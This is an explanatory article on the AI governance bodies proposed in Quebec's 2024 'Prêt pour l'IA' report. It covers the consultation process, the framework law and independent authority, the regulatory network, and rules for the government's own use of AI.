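# The AI governance bodies proposed in Quebec's "Prêt pour l'IA" report

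## The 2023 consultation behind the report

*Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), by Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy, is a report on how the Canadian province of Quebec should govern artificial intelligence. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, an advisory body on innovation, delivered it in January 2024 to the province's economy ministry, the Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie. The report's two main proposals are a framework law (*loi-cadre*), which would set general principles for AI and leave the details to regulations, and an authority, independent of ministers, to enforce that law.

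Luc Sirois, then chief innovator of Quebec and director general of the Council, directed the study. Gagnon-Turcotte, the Council's director for the adoption of innovation and AI, managed the project and wrote the report with Roy, the Council's strategic adviser on AI. Readers might not expect an economy ministry and an innovation council to call for regulation, which may explain why "Prêt pour l'IA" takes such care to argue that clear rules help companies innovate.

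### Why the government ordered the study

According to the ministry's figures, which Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite, Quebec had put about 800 million Canadian dollars into AI since 2017, on top of 500 million from the federal government. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months. In March 2023, a group of researchers and executives, including the Quebec computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for a pause of at least six months in developing advanced AI systems.

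The following month, the government gave the Council a mandate to lead a non-partisan, transparent and inclusive "collective reflection" on how to regulate AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy open their summary with the pause letter and then turn to the government's decision, but they don't claim that one led to the other. The concerns they attribute to the government were broader than the letter's and included the ethical principles that should apply to AI, liability when a system causes harm, and the environmental impact of training models.

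Quebec could also build on the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a voluntary set of ten principles that experts and citizens drew up in 2017 and 2018: well-being, respect for autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy say it strongly influenced the AI recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD. They also concede that its main weakness, which officials and companies had noticed, is that it is hard to put into practice. A hospital or a bank can learn little from the principle of "prudence" about what it must do before it buys a system. This difficulty is a large part of the case for a framework law, which could turn some of the principles into legal duties.

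### How the Council ran the consultation

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec and the ministry chose six themes, and the Council recruited 15 people to lead them. The Council's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024), its account of the process, lists them as follows.

| Theme | Co-leads |
|---|---|
| Governance framework for AI | Anne-Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke); Sophie Larivière-Mantha (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, the engineers' professional order) |
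| Investment in research and the private sector | Rémi Quirion (Fonds de recherche du Québec, the public research funder); Julien Billot (Scale AI); Luc Vinet (IVADO, a research and training consortium) |
| Use of AI by the state | Kathy Malas (CISSS de la Montérégie-Ouest, a regional health body); Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation); Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec, the public power company) |
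| Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (CIRANO, a research centre); Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) |
| Other effects on society | Lyse Langlois (Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI); Jocelyn Maclure (Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie); Sophie Fallaha (CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI) |
| Quebec's role in international AI governance | Valérie Pisano (Mila, a machine-learning institute); Catherine Régis (Université de Montréal) |

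Several of these people came from organisations in the field that had a direct interest in the outcome. The leads of the investment theme, for instance, included people from a research funder and a research consortium, and the final report recommends significant new spending on AI research. These interests do not make the advice wrong.

Mila was most involved in the international theme. Pisano was the institute's chief executive, and the Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's *Le rôle du Québec dans l’encadrement international de l’IA*, the dossier on that theme, also lists Justine Gauthier, Mila's director of corporate and legal affairs, in the leads' team, although Gauthier was not one of the official 15. The small group consulted nine people, one of them also from Mila, and held its workshop at the institute. Its boldest idea was a "CERN for AI", a publicly run international computing centre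 based in Montreal and modelled on the European physics laboratory. The final report supports a more modest version of the idea, in which such a body would have one chapter in Quebec.

Between May and October 2023, the Council and the co-leads held more than 25 meetings and workshops. They chose close to 250 participants from industry, the public service, universities, unions and non-profit organisations for their technical or social expertise on AI. An online questionnaire, open to everyone else from 8 June to 14 July, received 422 complete and valid contributions from individuals and organisations.

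A public forum followed in Montreal on 2 November. The master of ceremonies opened it with a fable that ChatGPT wrote in the style of La Fontaine, in which an owl arguing for caution prevails over a fox arguing for leaving technology alone. The Council usually puts attendance at about 1,500, but its activity report shows that this is the number of people who registered, of whom about 250 came in person.

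The figures show wide participation, but they are weaker evidence of what Quebecers in general think, because the experts were invited and the questionnaire drew people who already cared about the subject. The forum also influenced some parts of the work more than others. The governance group had finished its report by the end of October, so on that theme the public was responding to conclusions already written. However, the Council and the co-leads met once more, on 27 November, to work on the recommendations.

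The Council drew 37 recommendations from this work. The 12 main recommendations (RP-1 to RP-12) are those it expected to be decisive for a solid governance framework. The 25 complementary recommendations (RC-1 to RC-25) cover further aspects of regulation and the conditions for society to accept and adopt AI.

### Gaps in existing law, and a province's power to fill them

Participants in the consultation seem to have accepted that human rights law, civil liability, privacy law and administrative law all applied to AI, but they thought these laws were hard to use. A person who suspects that an algorithm has discriminated must prove it, even though the system's own developer may struggle to explain its results. When harm occurs, the law does not make clear how responsibility is divided among the designer, the seller and the professional who relied on the output. Generative AI had added another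 problem, because companies trained their models on vast amounts of material without its creators' consent.

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*, the governance group's dossier, is more specific about privacy law, which Quebec had reformed only in 2021. Some members pointed out that the new rules on automated decisions protect people only when the decision is entirely automated. The rules would therefore seem not to cover a decision in which an official plays even a small part. The members also found no rules on the quality of training data, and none aimed specifically at the designers of AI systems.

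One alternative was to let judges adapt the old law case by case. The group rejected this because case law develops slowly and unevenly, while companies need to know their obligations before they invest. The group also believed the questions called for political debate and a democratic decision.

Canada's constitution divides legislative power between the federal Parliament and the provinces, and AI, like the environment, belongs exclusively to neither. Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar at the University of Ottawa whom the governance group consulted, argued in *Policy Options* magazine in September 2023 that Quebec can and must fully exercise its jurisdiction over AI. In Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's summary of his argument, Ottawa can regulate AI through its power over international and interprovincial trade, which the courts have limited, and Quebec can do so through its exclusive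 powers over property, civil rights and matters of a local or private nature. The governance group agreed, and added that Quebec had already legislated on this basis in its 2021 privacy reform.

This shows that Quebec has the authority to act. The argument that it should act rested mainly on the shortcomings of the federal bill. Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Parliament never passed. The act would have imposed special controls on "high-impact" systems, but it did not cover public bodies or individuals, so a Quebec ministry could have used a high-risk system without being subject to it. The governance group thought the act would probably also not apply to a system that a company developed, sold and used entirely within Quebec, because the act was based on the federal trade power.

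The group also objected that the bill did not define a high-impact system and left the definition to regulations, which the federal executive alone would write. The bill set no date for those regulations and did not oblige the government to make them. The group worried about the minister's discretion to ban a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, because companies could not predict its use.

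Some participants raised the risk that a Quebec law would duplicate other rules. Small firms would also bear the cost of obeying two sets of rules, when many were already struggling with the 2021 privacy reform. The Council replied that Quebec should harmonise its rules with federal and international ones without making them identical. Quebec could go beyond those standards but should avoid contradicting them. This advice was sensible, but it was hard to carry out in January 2024 because the federal rules did not yet exist.

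### From the working group's proposals to the final report

Hulin and Larivière-Mantha led a group of about 25 experts, many of them law professors. Two regulators took part: Diane Poitras, president of the Commission d'accès à l'information, which oversees privacy, and Lise Estelle Brault of the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), which oversees finance. The two leads acknowledged that a tight summer schedule had left some questions without detailed treatment. The group made five recommendations:

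1. Build a new governance framework that can adapt quickly and that links existing regulators in a network, with the European Union's draft AI law as the most promising model.
2. Set up a temporary steering committee.
3. Draft a framework law.
4. Create an independent entity to apply it.
5. Keep up a dialogue with the public, and have the legislature review the whole arrangement periodically.

Most of this structure reached the final report. The framework law became RP-1, the independent authority RP-2 and the steering committee RP-12. Network governance appears among the objectives in RC-1, and the public dialogue is RC-3. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also kept the group's view that the law should bind public bodies, companies and individuals, with stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. These would range from no special control for a restaurant booking tool to a ban on scoring citizens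 by their behaviour.

The wording became weaker in other places. The group wanted to *create* an entity, whereas RP-2 refers to *delegating* powers to an authority, which could be new or existing. The group had made adequate funding a separate recommendation, but the final report leaves the question of resources to later studies. The group also wanted the law to include specific rules for generative AI, while Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy only suggest that prudence might call for treating the most capable models separately.

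The change to parliamentary review matters more. The group had criticised the federal bill for leaving so much to regulation, but it proposed a Quebec law that would do much the same, arguing that a fixed text could not keep up with the technology. As safeguards, an independent body would write the regulations after public consultation, and the legislature would periodically review the law, the regulations and the body's decisions. The final report keeps the consultation. On review, it suggests only that the law *could* provide for periodic re-examination of the authority's own statutes, to check that the authority still has the right degree of delegated power. This is a weaker safeguard, and it does not expressly give the task to the legislature.

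The steering committee's purpose also changed. The governance group intended it to be a "beta" version of the future authority. It would follow developments abroad, alert the government to urgent problems, publish guidance on good practice and help legislators draft the law, then disband once the law and the authority were in place. In the final report's summary, the committee's main task is to produce an action plan for all the recommendations, with a timetable and a list of who should do what. The government was to appoint the committee within three months.

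Most of the group's proposals that the governance chapter left out concerned people harmed by AI. The group had suggested a right to object to the use of an AI system, open even to people the system did not directly affect. It had proposed easing or reversing the burden of proof in favour of citizens, and looking at public support for victims who go to court. It also wanted the law to recognise harm to groups, including groups that human rights law does not traditionally protect. The chapter includes none of these proposals, although Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy name the lack of clear remedies for victims of algorithmic bias as one of the gaps in existing law. The closest they come to offering a remedy is allowing complaints to the new authority.

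The final report also omits the group's proposal for a complete separation between the authority's work on inspections, complaints and penalties, which was meant to prevent the same officials from investigating a company and then punishing it. The group had also wanted a register of AI systems in use across Quebec, open to the public or at least to regulators, but the final report proposes one only for the public administration. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not explain these omissions. They refer readers to the group's dossier for its further recommendations, so the Council did not necessarily reject these proposals, but it did not put them to the government under its own name.

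## The independent AI authority proposed in January 2024

In RP-1, the Council calls on the Quebec government to start work without delay on a framework law for the development and deployment of AI. In RP-2, it recommends that the government delegate responsibility for applying that law to an authority independent of the executive, along with the power to recommend and draft regulations to implement it. According to *Ready for AI*, a summary of the proposals by the law firm BLG, the Council issued the report on 5 February 2024, soon after delivering it to the economy ministry.

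The law would contain mostly principles, so much of what companies and ministries had to do would depend on the regulations. For example, the Council wants transparency among the guiding principles (RC-2), and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest turning it into people's right to know when they are dealing with an AI system while receiving a service from a company or public body. Later regulations could add duties for everyone or for one sector.

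### What the authority would do

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy list nine functions that would go to an independent entity. Six are typical of a regulator: inspection, compliance, certification, handling complaints, imposing administrative penalties and drafting regulations. The other three are monitoring the technology, educating the public, and helping organisations meet their obligations.

Certification would probably depend on audits. An auditor checks an AI system against standards written by experts, for example at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and may then issue a certificate. The auditor could be a public agency or a private firm. The state would have to decide by regulation who may audit, when an audit is compulsory and which standards apply. However, the working group noted in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's governance dossier that industry dominates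 the bodies that write technical standards, and that human rights are not their main concern. Certificates alone would therefore protect people's rights only weakly.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy don't specify penalty amounts, but they say penalties should deter and should vary with the risk and the size of the company, to discourage the web giants from taking excessive risks without driving start-ups away. The rules would introduce controls and penalties gradually, so the authority might have duties to enforce before it had strong means of doing so.

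In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, the working group feared that companies would treat fines as an ordinary operating expense, as some do with environmental fines. It therefore wanted the authority to be able to ban a system, or order its withdrawal from the market or the destruction of a model. The final report's governance chapter mentions none of these powers, although the term "administrative penalties" might cover some of them.

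Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also encourage the authority to run regulatory "sandboxes", in which a company tests a new product on a small scale and for a fixed time. The regulator supervises the test and exempts the company from certain rules. Canada's securities regulators already do this for financial technology firms, which can obtain exemptions faster than through the usual procedure. Sandboxes also let the regulator find out whether its rules suit the technology before it applies them to everyone.

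### Why the authority would write regulations

The main reason for delegating this power is that the risks of AI change quickly. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy want the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They suggest four levels of risk, which closely follow those in the European Union's draft AI law.

| Risk level | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Surveillance of a population; manipulation of children or vulnerable people |
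| High | Binding rules | Biometric identification in aviation or health; management of infrastructure |
| Limited | Minimum standards of transparency | A chatbot that answers a company's customers |
| Minimal or none | No special control | Software that sorts products from an assembly line |

A customer-service chatbot, for instance, would fall into the limited category. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy consider using generative AI to diagnose illness high-risk. If companies began to offer diagnoses through their chatbots, the authority could place that use in the higher category by regulation. To change a classification written into the law, the National Assembly, Quebec's legislature, would have to amend it.

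Much would depend on how the authority sorted systems into these levels. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy concede that it will be extremely hard to anticipate every risk, and hard to measure or rank the known ones, but offer no criteria for doing so. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, experts in the working group proposed asking whether a system affects one group disproportionately, whether people can escape its results, how unequal the power is between them and its operator, and how hard the damage would be to undo. The group wanted the law to contain both the criteria and a method for revising the classification. This would have limited the authority's discretion while still letting it act quickly.

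The dossier also records a criticism of the whole approach. Regulators who treat some risks, such as bias in algorithms, as inherent in a technology may come to accept even serious harm as something to weigh against economic gains.

Foundation models are the exception to the rule about regulating uses. Developers train these large models on very broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give GPT-3, LLaMA and DALL-E as examples. Because such a model has no single use by which to classify it, separate rules have been suggested for the most powerful ones, to avoid a loss of control.

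The working group gave fuller reasons for special rules on powerful models in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier. Errors in a foundation model pass into every application built on it. If many organisations rely on the same model, they may all act the same way at once, which could destabilise financial markets. Some models also develop abilities that their designers did not foresee. Neither text sets a threshold for deciding which models are powerful enough to need special rules, so the legislature or the authority would have to decide this too.

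Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argue that independence from ministers would make the authority more agile and more innovative. This is not obvious, since the authority would have to consult industry and citizens on every draft regulation, and a minister might move faster.

A better argument for an independent authority starts from a condition in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier that the people who revise the classification should be independent of the organisations that develop or use AI. Ministries and police forces use AI, and the framework law would bind public bodies, so a minister who wrote the regulations would be setting rules for the government's own systems.

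It is less clear how much power the authority would have. The working group wanted it to *adopt* regulations. RP-2 refers to *recommending* and *drawing up* regulations, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write elsewhere that the government should delegate its regulatory power "at least in part". On a narrow reading, the authority would write the regulations and ministers would decide whether they came into force. The government could then block a rule inconvenient for its own ministries, and the authority would lose much of the independence that RP-2 calls for.

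### Network governance

Companies and public bodies use AI in every field, and many of those fields already have a regulator. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy therefore want the authority to coordinate existing bodies, each acting within its own powers. They name 17 bodies that had begun work on AI and might join such a network. Grouped by role, they are:

| Role | Bodies |
|---|---|
| Quebec regulators and rights bodies | AMF (finance); Commission d'accès à l'information (privacy); Office des professions (regulated professions); Office de la protection du consommateur (consumers); Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse (human rights) |
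| Bodies that answer to the National Assembly | Protecteur du citoyen (ombudsman); Vérificateur général (auditor general); Élections Québec |
| Advisory and expert bodies | Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie; Conseil du statut de la femme; Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec; Institut national d'excellence en santé et en services sociaux; Commission des partenaires du marché du travail; Comité consultatif du travail et de la main-d'œuvre |
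| Quebec standards body | Bureau de normalisation du Québec |
| Federal bodies | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada; Standards Council of Canada |

The list probably overstates how ready the network was. Many of its members advise but have no power to regulate companies. According to a note in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, the working group knew of no AI work by the Bureau de normalisation du Québec.

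Within the network, the authority could receive a mandate to direct the other regulators' work on AI. It would also support them as they updated their rules or carried out inspections and investigations. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give the example of a company whose AI system has intruded on Quebecers' privacy. The authority, the Commission d'accès à l'information and the federal privacy commissioner could investigate it together. They do not say who would lead or who would impose the penalty. The privacy regulators would bring their legal powers and experience, and the authority would presumably bring technical knowledge of AI.

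The authority could, for example, support the professional orders, which regulate professions such as medicine and engineering. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, an order can already make an outside standard compulsory for its members. It could therefore require them to use only AI systems certified to that standard. The authority could help each order choose a standard, so that doctors and engineers do not face contradictory requirements.

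Giving the authority power to direct other bodies would be harder than having it support them. The ombudsman, the auditor general and Élections Québec answer to the National Assembly, which protects them from pressure by the government they oversee. The ombudsman might have to examine a complaint about the authority, or the auditor general might have to audit it, and neither could do so credibly while taking its instructions on AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not discuss this conflict. The framework law could resolve it by letting the authority coordinate ordinary regulators but only advise these three bodies. Quebec could seek agreements with the two federal bodies but could not give them orders.

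In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, the working group said the authority should not replace existing regulators or take away their core functions. Some experts still worried about the cost, the duplication of federal institutions and the administrative burden of running a network. The group kept its proposal because it thought AI cut across too many fields for traditional forms of regulation.

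In March 2023, the British government proposed a cheaper alternative to creating a new authority. According to the same dossier, existing regulators would receive five principles and have a year to issue guidance, with central coordination but no new law at first and no extra money or powers. This approach can leave gaps where no regulator has the power to act, and one purpose of Quebec's authority was to fill such gaps.

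### The AMF and the Office des professions as models

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy offer two Quebec institutions as inspiration. One is the AMF, which regulates finance under its own founding law and enforces many others, including laws on insurers, securities, deposit institutions and credit assessment agents. Several of these laws give it specific powers to make regulations, and it also educates the public. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy see the AMF as proof that Quebec can entrust wide powers to an expert body in a technical field.

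The Office des professions is a closer model for a framework law. The Professional Code sets general rules for Quebec's professional system, and 25 other laws define the activities reserved for particular professions. The Office supervises the system and has regulatory functions, while the Conseil interprofessionnel advises the Office and the minister responsible. An AI law could similarly set common principles, with more precise rules for health, finance or employment.

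The AI authority described in RP-2 would have to coordinate regulators that have their own laws and may consider themselves its equals. Neither institution has quite that job. The AMF regulates one sector directly, and the Office oversees professional orders within a single legal system.

The two models also leave open how independent of ministers the AI authority should be. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy call the AMF an independent body, but they describe its powers and not its relations with ministers. A body with wide powers can still depend on a minister who appoints its head, controls its budget or approves its regulations. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not say how either institution stands on these points, or what arrangement they want for the AI authority. The professional system clearly has a responsible minister, so citing it as a model does not settle the question.

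### The forums and committees around the authority

The Council did not want experts and politicians to govern AI alone, so in RC-3 it proposed a permanent forum where the AI sector, regulators and civil society would discuss AI, possibly with the authority as host. It modelled the forum on that of Quebec's health and welfare commissioner, in which 18 citizens from across the province and 9 experts deliberate on subjects such as emergency rooms or prescription drugs. Members of the commissioner's forum serve three years and meet three to five times a year.

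The commissioner chooses the subjects for that forum. If the AI authority did the same, it could keep its own most contested decisions off the agenda. The membership might also differ, because RC-3 refers to the AI sector, regulators and civil society, and does not guarantee ordinary citizens the two-thirds majority they have in the health forum.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest two options for elected members, though neither is a numbered recommendation. The National Assembly could ask an existing parliamentary committee to study AI, or it could set up a cross-party group like the one British parliamentarians created in January 2017. The British group is an informal body that gathers evidence, commissions research and holds round tables. A Quebec version could help members understand AI, but a formal committee would be better placed to examine the authority's work. A related proposal, RC-4,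 is to train provincial and municipal officials and regulators' staff to make better decisions about AI.

For employment, the Council chose the Commission des partenaires du marché du travail, which brings together labour-market groups and advises the government on workforce policy. The commission had recently set up a centre of expertise on the digital transition. RC-6 would turn it into a forum that assesses the effects of AI on jobs, develops strategies to increase the benefits and reduce the harm for workers, and produces tools for responsible use in workplaces. The forum would have no power to bind employers, so binding protection would have to come from the review of labour law and social policy that the Council recommends in RP-3.

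Élections Québec had already started to consider AI. In an October 2023 consultation document, the chief electoral officer asked whether Quebec should ban bots and AI from distributing political advertising. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy thought the institution's resources were too limited for it to identify all the risks, such as attempts to use AI to interfere in an election. RC-7 would strengthen Élections Québec's capacity to study the effects of AI on elections, protect democracy from harmful uses and explore how AI could support public deliberation.

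RC-7 also includes an interdisciplinary committee to support the institution's work. In the formal list of recommendations, Élections Québec would set up the committee, but in the chapter on democracy, the state would. The first version is safer, since a government that will stand for re-election should not choose the electoral body's advisers.

Most of these bodies could exist before the framework law. In RP-12, the Council called for one of them, the transitional steering committee, to be set up without delay. Its three-month deadline fell around April 2024. The committee would include AI experts, civil servants, and people from companies, civil society and regulators such as the AMF.

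As well as preparing the action plan, the committee could take on the tasks the working group had proposed for it. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also kept the group's description of it as a "beta" version of the authority. The committee could test whether regulators were willing to work as a network, but without legal powers it could not test inspections or penalties, which are likely to be the most contested part of the authority's work. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not say who would chair the committee, how long it would last or what it would cost.

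### Checks on the authority, and decisions left for later

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy recognise that a body with delegated power must meet high standards of transparency and accountability. They would require it to consult the AI sector and citizens on every draft regulation, and they suggest periodically reviewing how much power it should hold. These checks apply mainly to the authority's rules rather than its decisions in individual cases. The governance chapter does not explain how a company could appeal against a penalty or how a person could challenge the rejection of a complaint.

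The working group considered appeals. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, some experts suggested that the decisions of an administrative tribunal should be final, subject only to review by the Superior Court. This would avoid several layers of litigation, but it would also make the tribunal's independence very important, especially if the authority could ban a product.

The Council did not decide whether to create a new body or expand an existing one. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give a European example of each option. The EU's AI law would require every member state to name a national supervisory authority. Spain set up a new agency in August 2023, before any other member state, while France was considering giving the role to its data protection regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés.

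Quebec's closest equivalent to the French option would be to expand the Commission d'accès à l'information. It already has investigators and legal powers, so it could start sooner and probably at lower cost. But many of the harms that concerned the Council, such as election disinformation or unsafe medical advice, are not mainly about personal data. A new body could cover them all from the start, though it would have to recruit scarce specialists and get older regulators to cooperate.

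Companies also needed to know how the authority's rules would fit with those of other governments. BLG praised the Council's rigour but warned that a Quebec bill would create interoperability problems with draft laws elsewhere. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted Quebec to use international technical standards to reduce these problems, but the authority could not settle the details until those other laws existed.

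"Prêt pour l'IA" leaves the authority's budget to further studies, along with the choice of body, its precise powers and how it would work. The report recommends at least 100 to 120 million dollars a year for a programme of public-sector AI projects, but gives no comparable estimate for the authority that would have to supervise such projects.

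## Proposals for ministries, public bodies and research institutes

The independent authority could not start work until the National Assembly had passed a law, but the government could set rules for its own use of AI without waiting. The government is also a very large potential user, with spending and investment of more than 137 billion dollars, about a quarter of Quebec's GDP in 2023. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy expect AI to help public bodies triage patients, identify pupils at risk of dropping out and fill in forms for citizens. They want the state to use more AI and to control it more strictly, and these aims sometimes conflict.

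### The 2021 strategy and its gaps

Quebec already had a plan. On 30 June 2021, the Gouvernement du Québec (2021) launched its strategy for integrating AI into the public administration, which runs until 2026. The Integration Strategy rests on five principles:

1. The aim of improving services and the performance of the administration guides the state's work on AI.
2. The state respects its employees and supports them through the change.
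3. The state does not compromise fairness or privacy when it develops or deploys AI.
4. Officials are responsible for decisions at all times and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.
5. The administration draws on Quebec's expertise in AI and keeps close ties with the people who work in the field.

The fourth principle matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. But an official who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day may be responsible in name only. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle par l'état* (2024), the working group on the state's use of AI saw this problem and wanted citizens to know who is accountable for a system and who can overturn a decision based on its output.

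The strategy also has 11 objectives. According to a summary sheet from the Gouvernement du Québec, they include training staff, making data usable by AI systems, and buying AI quickly and securely within the rules on public contracts.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy call the strategy a solid base, but object that the government wrote it before generative AI and chatbots such as ChatGPT emerged. They want the government to define "AI", "generative AI" and "responsible" development precisely, and to give officials a guide to generative tools. The Gouvernement du Québec (2025) later published such a guide. They also propose updating the strategy continuously instead of every five years, and reviewing its main measures every year instead of every two.

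These changes are part of RC-20, which calls on the government to quickly strengthen its internal governance of AI. The rest of RC-20 covers monitoring AI systems, involving the people they affect, and attaching conditions to public money. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also encourage ministries and public bodies with ambitions in AI to set up data and AI committees that would report to management or the board.

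The working group also proposed a body outside the individual ministries to supervise AI across the state and advise the government on its projects. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, some members wanted this body to be able to punish public bodies that used AI irresponsibly, while others preferred to give it audit powers. In the final report, the independent authority would do much of this work, because the framework law would also apply to public bodies. Until that law took effect, ministries would largely supervise themselves.

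### The register, the impact assessment and outside evaluation

RC-21 calls for a public register of the AI systems deployed in the administration. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), which is responsible for digital technology in government, had already begun collecting the information. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy want each entry to explain clearly a system's main characteristics, purpose, functions and effects.

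Information that a ministry collects to manage projects may not be what citizens need. For example, a questionnaire on AI use from La Financière agricole du Québec, a public body that serves farmers, covers expected benefits and estimated costs and includes a list of techniques such as "probabilistic reasoning". A farmer could not learn from the answers whether an AI system had contributed to a decision about an application. The register would probably need separate questions about who is affected and how.

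In RC-22, the Council asks for a Quebec version of two federal instruments, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, writing in January 2024, say the directive lets a federal AI system make a final decision in a case only if officials have established that the decision will have a low impact. The institution must tell the people concerned that it will use, or has used, AI to make or support the decision. Depending on the possible impact, it may also have to arrange an expert review of the system and publish the results.

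The assessment is a questionnaire that helps institutions apply the directive. It has more than 50 questions about the risks of a system and more than 30 about ways to reduce them. Officials have to consider the system's data quality, its model, and whether staff understand the tool. The assessment's weakness is that the institution that wants the system also answers the questions.

The Council wants an independent third party to periodically evaluate any AI system likely to have a high impact on citizens or public employees. Before and after deployment, the evaluators would check that the system works as intended, respects people's rights, makes good predictions or fair decisions, and can resist cyberattacks. The government would publish the results.

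Evaluators can do little if a supplier refuses to let them examine its product, so Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy want the government always to obtain and keep the right to have its systems and their components evaluated. Suppliers could not use trade secrets or licence terms to prevent this. This may be one of the most useful proposals in the chapter, because a ministry can write it into its next contract without any new law.

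The Council wants Quebec's version of the federal directive to apply to every AI system in the administration, at least until the framework law exists. This is the main difference from the federal directive, which covers only administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit, and some personnel practices, such as using AI to process CVs. The federal directive does not cover tools for communicating with the public.

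### An illustration: a chatbot that answers benefit questions

In a hypothetical example, a ministry puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits. A woman who has just lost her job asks whether she can apply for help while she owns a car. The chatbot wrongly answers that she cannot, and she does not apply.

If a ministry used a chatbot to give information about benefits, the Council's proposals would require it to tell users that they were dealing with an AI system and to enter the chatbot in the register. The ministry might explain in its entry that the chatbot runs on a large language model, that it does not decide claims, and that a wrong answer could lead someone to give up money they are owed.

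For the impact assessment, officials would have to find out whether the chatbot uses the current benefit rules, how often it makes mistakes and whether staff know its limits. Its knowledge of Quebec would be a particular concern. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy reproduce an exchange in which a member of the Council's team asked ChatGPT which song by the Quebec group Beau Dommage a famous Quebec singer had covered. ChatGPT named a song, but credited covers of it to two singers who had made no well-known version and wrongly denied that Félix Leclerc had recorded it. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy blame a lack of Quebec material in the training data. A chatbot could make similar mistakes about a benefit that exists only in Quebec.

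If the ministry rated the chatbot as high-impact, an outside evaluator would test it before launch. The evaluator could ask it several hundred questions with known answers, check whether people who write French poorly get worse advice, and try to make it reveal personal information. The evaluator would repeat the tests after launch, perhaps when the benefit rules changed. The ministry would then publish the results.

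The federal directive, as Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy describe it, would require none of this, because the chatbot only communicates with the public and makes no administrative decision. The woman in the example has not received a refusal, so she has nothing to appeal, even though she has lost as much as if an official had wrongly rejected her claim. This is a good reason for RC-22's wider scope.

The wider scope would not guarantee an outside evaluation, however. The Council's risk scale for the framework law puts customer-service chatbots in the limited category. If officials put the benefits chatbot there too, no outsider would have to test it. Officials would do better to classify a system by the consequences of its errors than by whether it formally makes a decision.

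In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, the working group also calls for quality checks on the answers that AI systems give to citizens, and for a way to reach a human when an answer seems unsatisfactory. Outside evaluation might provide the quality checks, at least for high-impact systems, but the final report's chapter on the state does not include access to a human. That access would help the woman only if she suspected that the answer was wrong, so the ministry would need both safeguards.

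### Purchasing, participation and the "IA pour le Québec" fund

The government can also influence AI through what it buys. Purchases under Quebec's law on public contracts exceeded $16 billion in 2019–2020. The law already directs public bodies to favour including at least one condition on a purchase's environmental, social or economic responsibility. According to Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, ministries had no clear guidance on what condition to set for an AI system.

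RC-24 would fill this gap with environmental, economic, ethical, legal and social criteria, which the government would write with the AI sector and the public. The criteria would apply to calls for tender and to grants for research and business development. Some researchers had asked for such criteria, but the participants in the research workshop also complained about paperwork. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé* (2024), they thought researchers were already overwhelmed by the tasks funding bodies set them. With a long list of criteria, applicants might write good applications without changing their research.

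In RC-23, the Council asks for a plan to involve citizens and public employees in designing, deploying and evaluating systems that may affect them. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy want them involved from the start of a project. They think this would bring out the concerns of marginalised communities, which biased systems often harm most, and make employees more willing to accept the technology. They suggest "living laboratories", in which citizens and officials develop and test systems together in real settings. They also note that Quebec's law on the state's information resources prioritises simpler services and organisational performance. RC-23 would not give participants the power to stop a project, so a ministry could consult them and then carry on as planned.

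The largest proposal for the state is RP-11, a fund called "IA pour le Québec" ("AI for Quebec"). The MCN had set up a team of experts, begun to document typical uses of AI and nearly finished a tool for identifying promising projects. But public bodies had started few projects, partly because they lacked money. The fund would be open to ministries, public bodies, state-owned companies and municipalities, starting with those responsible for essential tasks such as health care, education and action on climate change.

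Some towns had already started using AI on a small scale. Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu used it to find holes and cracks in its 650 kilometres of roads, and Trois-Rivières used it to predict water quality at a beach and decide when to close the beach. Neither use poses much risk to people's rights, but the larger projects in health and education that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy have in mind would need closer supervision.

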